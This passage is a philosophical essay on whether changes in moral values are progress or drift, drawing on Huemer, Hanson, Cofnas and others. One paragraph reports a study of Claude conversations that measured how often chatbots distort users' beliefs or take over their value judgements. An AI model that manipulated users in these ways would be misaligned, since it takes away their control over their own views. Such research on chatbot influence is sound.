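The researcher Stuart Armstrong similarly distinguishes two kinds of change in a society's values. In one kind, people who were treated badly come to be treated better, as when slavery declined. Armstrong thinks that almost everyone in history would have agreed that a slave was better off free, if nobody else lost anything by freeing him. Defenders of slavery usually claimed that some people were better off enslaved, which was nearly always false, or that other people gained enough to justify it. We can expect more changes like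 this as people learn how to help one another and can better afford to.

Other values seem to drift rather than improve. Our ancestors might be horrified that we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours and rarely see our second cousins. They might grant that courts are fairer than duels and still despise us for letting officials defend our honour. Societies also differ over the right balance between honesty and tact, or pride and humility, and Armstrong sees no reason to think the balance is improving.

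The distinction is useful, but abolition fits it less well than Armstrong suggests. Someone can agree that freedom is better for the slave without agreeing that slavery is wrong. Clara knew that the labourers suffered and approved of the system anyway. Some slaveholders also valued racial hierarchy for its own sake. Before the American Civil War, Harris, a spokesman for Mississippi, declared that the state would rather see all its white people die than live as equals with black people. Learning new facts about sugar or cotton would not have made him accept abolition.

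Commenters on *Value evolution* disagreed about how a visitor from the past would react to us. One thought a Roman would be more surprised that we can feed ourselves without slaves than horrified that we have none. Another replied that visitors from the past would be disgusted to find women in authority and gay people living in peace. Both could be right about different visitors. A Roman who kept slaves only because he needed labor for the harvest would welcome the tractor, but one who enjoyed his rank would miss having people beneath him.

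### When good reasoning makes things worse

A change can satisfy a person's earlier standards and still be for the worse, if those standards were bad. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) quotes Kumar's example of a vegetarian who asks a dog owner how factory farming differs from dog fighting, which the owner abhors. Kumar expects the owner to change his mind about meat. But suppose the owner is much surer that eating meat is acceptable than that dog fighting is wrong. He finds no difference between factory farming and dog fighting, so he stops condemning dog fights and begins to attend them. His reasoning meets his earlier standards, but the change is for the worse because more dogs suffer.

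Hopster notes that consistency has often led societies to exclude people as well as include them. In a commentary on Kumar and Campbell's book, Joshua May likewise objects that their model of moral change isn't inherently progressive. But Kumar and Campbell expect reasoning to favour inclusion and equality when people are well informed and their institutions let them reason together. Those conditions would help a man who believed that pigs feel no pain, but they might not help the dog owner, who could know all the facts and still keep the wrong one of his two judgements.

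The earlier person's agreement is therefore good evidence that a change wasn't random drift, but weaker evidence that it was an improvement. The test can also reject real improvements. A boy who grows up enjoying cruelty may become a better man only by coming to care about something he would once have laughed at.

### Legitimate ways to change someone's values

Ammann suggests judging a change of values by how it came about. In one example, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann calls the man's change legitimate because he directed it and could have stopped at any point. The woman had little such control. A legitimate change need not be a good one, since a person can freely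 cultivate a taste for cruelty. But we can criticise a change as illegitimate even if we can't say whether the new values are better.

The same question arises when people consult chatbots about their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They treat it as harmless for a chatbot to correct a user's factual mistakes, or to help her clarify her own values by offering several perspectives. Their concern is with chatbots that distort a user's picture of reality or take over her value judgements. If she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, for example, a chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or it might press her into putting economic needs above nature without changing her factual beliefs. They found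 a severe risk of distorting reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and signs that this had happened in 0.048 per cent. They detected no case in which a user had adopted a distorted value judgement, but a transcript rarely reveals what someone valued beforehand. In Ammann's terms, correction and clarification leave the user in control of her values, while pressure she doesn't notice gives her no chance to resist. Correction produces model-updating and clarification helps with value-inference, so legitimacy is most in doubt when a conversation changes the weights a user gives her values.

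### Progress as the use of moral capacities

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, hold that a change is moral progress in the full sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or results in significant part from people using them. These capacities include grasping moral concepts, following moral arguments, caring about consistency and acting from moral motives.

If a natural change in the environment had wiped out most deadly germs, millions of people would have lived longer, but Buchanan and Powell would not call this moral progress, because no one brought it about. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the free men in his empire. If he only wanted taxes and soldiers, Buchanan and Powell would call his edict moral progress in a weaker sense, but not in the full one. The fall in murder in Europe may also have begun with self-interest,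 as kings punished killers and trade rewarded peaceful dealings. It became progress in the full sense as people came to believe that killing strangers was wrong and no longer needed the threat of hanging to deter them.

By this definition, a British slaveholder who took the government's compensation without changing his moral views contributed to progress only in the weaker sense. A Quaker who freed his slaves because slavery contradicted his faith contributed in the full sense. All three processes can contribute in this full sense. Ruth and Mei used their moral capacities, and Daniel may qualify too, because Buchanan and Powell count a wider sympathy for suffering beings as an improvement in moral motivation.

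Buchanan and Powell's definition, however, is little help against the random-drift objection. They begin with a list of apparent improvements, such as the decline of slavery and the growth of women's rights, and work out what these have in common. A sceptic will point out that people with modern values wrote the list. The definition measures progress only against the previous state of affairs, so it doesn't require knowing where progress ends, but it still requires knowing which direction is better.

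### Does reasoned change last longer?

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* reports that Kumar and Campbell expect reasoned change to outlast change that spreads by fashion or prestige. If they are right, the process matters even to someone who doubts that it can show which view is better, because it affects how easily a good change can be undone.

A direct test of the claim would have to follow both people who had reasoned their way to a view and people who had copied it. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Rokeach's students kept their new ranking for more than a year, but Bohm's students went back to their old views on the death penalty. The fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage would fit the claim if most of those who withdrew their support had only been following their leaders, but nobody knows whether they had.

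Feelings may preserve a norm as well as reasons do. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, cites research by Shaun Nichols on medieval etiquette, which found that rules against things people find disgusting, such as spitting at table, were much more likely to survive to the present than other rules. Etiquette is very different from slavery, but the sight of someone in pain also upsets people, and Nichols thinks this helps rules against harm endure. If so, Daniel's new feeling for hens might last longer than Mei's argument about dogs. Durability is also a poor guide to merit, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

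### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have moved towards liberalism rather than drifting at random, and that moral truth best explains this. He uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. He estimates that murders in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. (Buchanan and Powell put the fall at about fiftyfold since 1450, so such estimates are rough.) Judicial torture and legal slavery, once common, have disappeared from most or all of the world. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

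Huemer gives three reasons to think this trend is not a random walk. Views on many separate issues have moved in ways that fit together, they have kept moving in the same direction for centuries, and nearly every society has taken part. He argues that genes can't explain the trend because views can change too quickly, as when racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades. Separate economic explanations would require a coincidence. If industry made slavery unprofitable, something else must have made torture seem less useful and votes for women more attractive at about the same time.

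Huemer's own explanation assumes that human reason can grasp some moral truths, though not reliably. In any generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, and they take a step towards the truth without seeing all of it. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so society follows them, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. Huemer claims that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then we could have predicted that people would eventually condemn and abolish it. He doesn't claim that its injustice physically caused it to end.

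### What learning should look like

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Testing Moral Progress* that the steady trend is evidence against moral learning. When rational people learn, they can't predict which way their beliefs will move, because if they could, they would already have changed their beliefs.

Suppose a woman thinks it 20 per cent likely that slavery is wrong, and is about to hear a former slave speak. She thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of finding his testimony compelling if slavery is wrong, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. That gives her a 48 per cent chance of finding it compelling. If she does, her confidence that slavery is wrong rises to 33 per cent. Otherwise it falls to about 8 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 20 per cent, so she can't expect her confidence to rise or fall on average.

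An onlooker who already knew that slavery was wrong would instead expect the testimony to be compelling 80 per cent of the time, and her confidence to rise to 28 per cent on average. A trend on a single issue is therefore compatible with rational learning, but a trend across many issues for centuries is harder to reconcile with it, since rational people would have noticed the pattern and adjusted their views in advance. Hanson's argument applies to ideal learners, so it doesn't refute Huemer's account, in which people start out biased and can take only small steps away from what their neighbours think.

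Hanson draws two other predictions from the idea that moral views change through learning. They should change fastest when people are acquiring the most relevant information, so anyone who thinks we have learned more in the last two centuries must explain what we learned from. Mass literacy and cheap printing might be part of the answer. Moral learning should also spread around the world, because people who know what others believe can learn from them. Learning therefore can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time. Huemer can reply that scientific knowledge has spread unevenly too, and that some people in rich countries still think the Earth is about six thousand years old.

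### Testing whether separate cultures converge

One reader of *Whither Moral Progress?* proposed counting how often moral views reverse direction. Ten shifts in a row give nine chances to reverse, and a random walk would reverse four or five times on average. If each shift had an 80 per cent chance of going in the liberal direction, we would expect about three reversals. Ten shifts are too few to distinguish the two cases, so the test needs a long record. It should also start with issues chosen without knowing how they turned out.

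In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes comparing many cultures over centuries or even millennia. He imagines scoring each culture on 26 values from −1 to +1. If societies approach moral truth over time, and the correct score on racial equality is +0.8, then cultures near +0.8 should tend to stay there, and a culture at −0.6 should move towards +0.8 with some setbacks. He calls such values "magnetic". If values only drift, no score should be hard to leave, and trends in one culture should not match trends in others.

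Nobody has carried out such a survey. As *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) notes, the evidence from recent decades is mixed. Modernisation has moved many societies towards secular values and self-expression, but unevenly, and values can move back. Societies can also move in the same direction without converging. If one country goes from 2 to 5 on a ten-point scale of liberalism while another goes from 6 to 9, both have become more liberal, but the gap between them is unchanged. Hanson thinks this is mostly what has happened.

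Even if societies really are converging on the same values, the cause might not be that those values are true. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character observes that people in a dozen civilisations have also converged on wearing neckties. They did so by copying one another, and societies copy values too. Hopster gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments negotiated at the United Nations in 1948. A fair test would need cultures that had little contact with one another, and few of those are left.

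### Wealth, self-interest and sympathy

Hanson favours wealth as the explanation for the liberal trend. Richer countries hold more liberal values, countries become more liberal as they get richer, and an unusually large rise in wealth brings an unusually large shift toward these values. Huemer had objected that aristocrats were rich and secure, yet oppressed everyone else. But a country's wealth can have effects that a person's wealth doesn't. For instance, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones.

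Hopster argues that the trends Huemer lists were not independent, so their coincidence needs less explaining. Campaigners for women's rights and racial equality borrowed each other's language and tactics. Many countries industrialised at about the same time and drew similar lessons from two world wars. As they came to trade and deal with one another, they also faced similar problems of cooperation, which similar norms could solve. Moral argument theory offers another rival explanation, since arguments about harm and fairness persuade people on all sides.

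Cofnas attributes the liberal trend mainly to self-interest, because most people dislike being bullied. He reports that no known group of nomadic foragers lets one man give another orders. Farming brought kings and armies that ordinary people could not resist. When ordinary people later gained power, they again demanded protection from abuse, so on this account the trend is partly a return to an older pattern. One group's successful revolution could also encourage another group to demand the same rights. Self-interest can't explain why people came to care about animals, which have never demanded anything, so Cofnas adds that life in safer societies made people more sensitive to suffering. He regards this sympathy as a product of evolution, not as a way of perceiving moral truth.

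In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) replies that Cofnas's explanation counts against only one kind of moral realism and supports another. If what is right depends on what people could rationally accept given their interests, pursuing those interests might lead them towards it. Cofnas claims only to have blocked an argument for realism, since realists and their opponents can both expect convergence on liberal values.

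Huemer's strongest point is that we would expect genes and culture to bias people towards their own family and tribe, and belief in equality conflicts with that bias. But people at the bottom of a hierarchy have an interest in equality whatever their biases. Wealth also helps to predict which countries will be more liberal and when, which moral truth alone does not. The liberal trend is therefore good evidence against pure drift but weak evidence for moral truth. A country that became much poorer would provide a further test. Its liberal values should weaken if wealth sustains them, but people who had learned that slavery is wrong should go on believing it.

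Even if wealth caused the whole trend, earlier people might have welcomed much of it. A poor farmer may keep a bonded labourer because he can't bring in the harvest alone, hope to free him one day, and do so after buying a tractor. Wealth let him act on values he already held. But if prosperity leads his grandchildren to care about strangers as much as about their own family, he might think their values had become worse.
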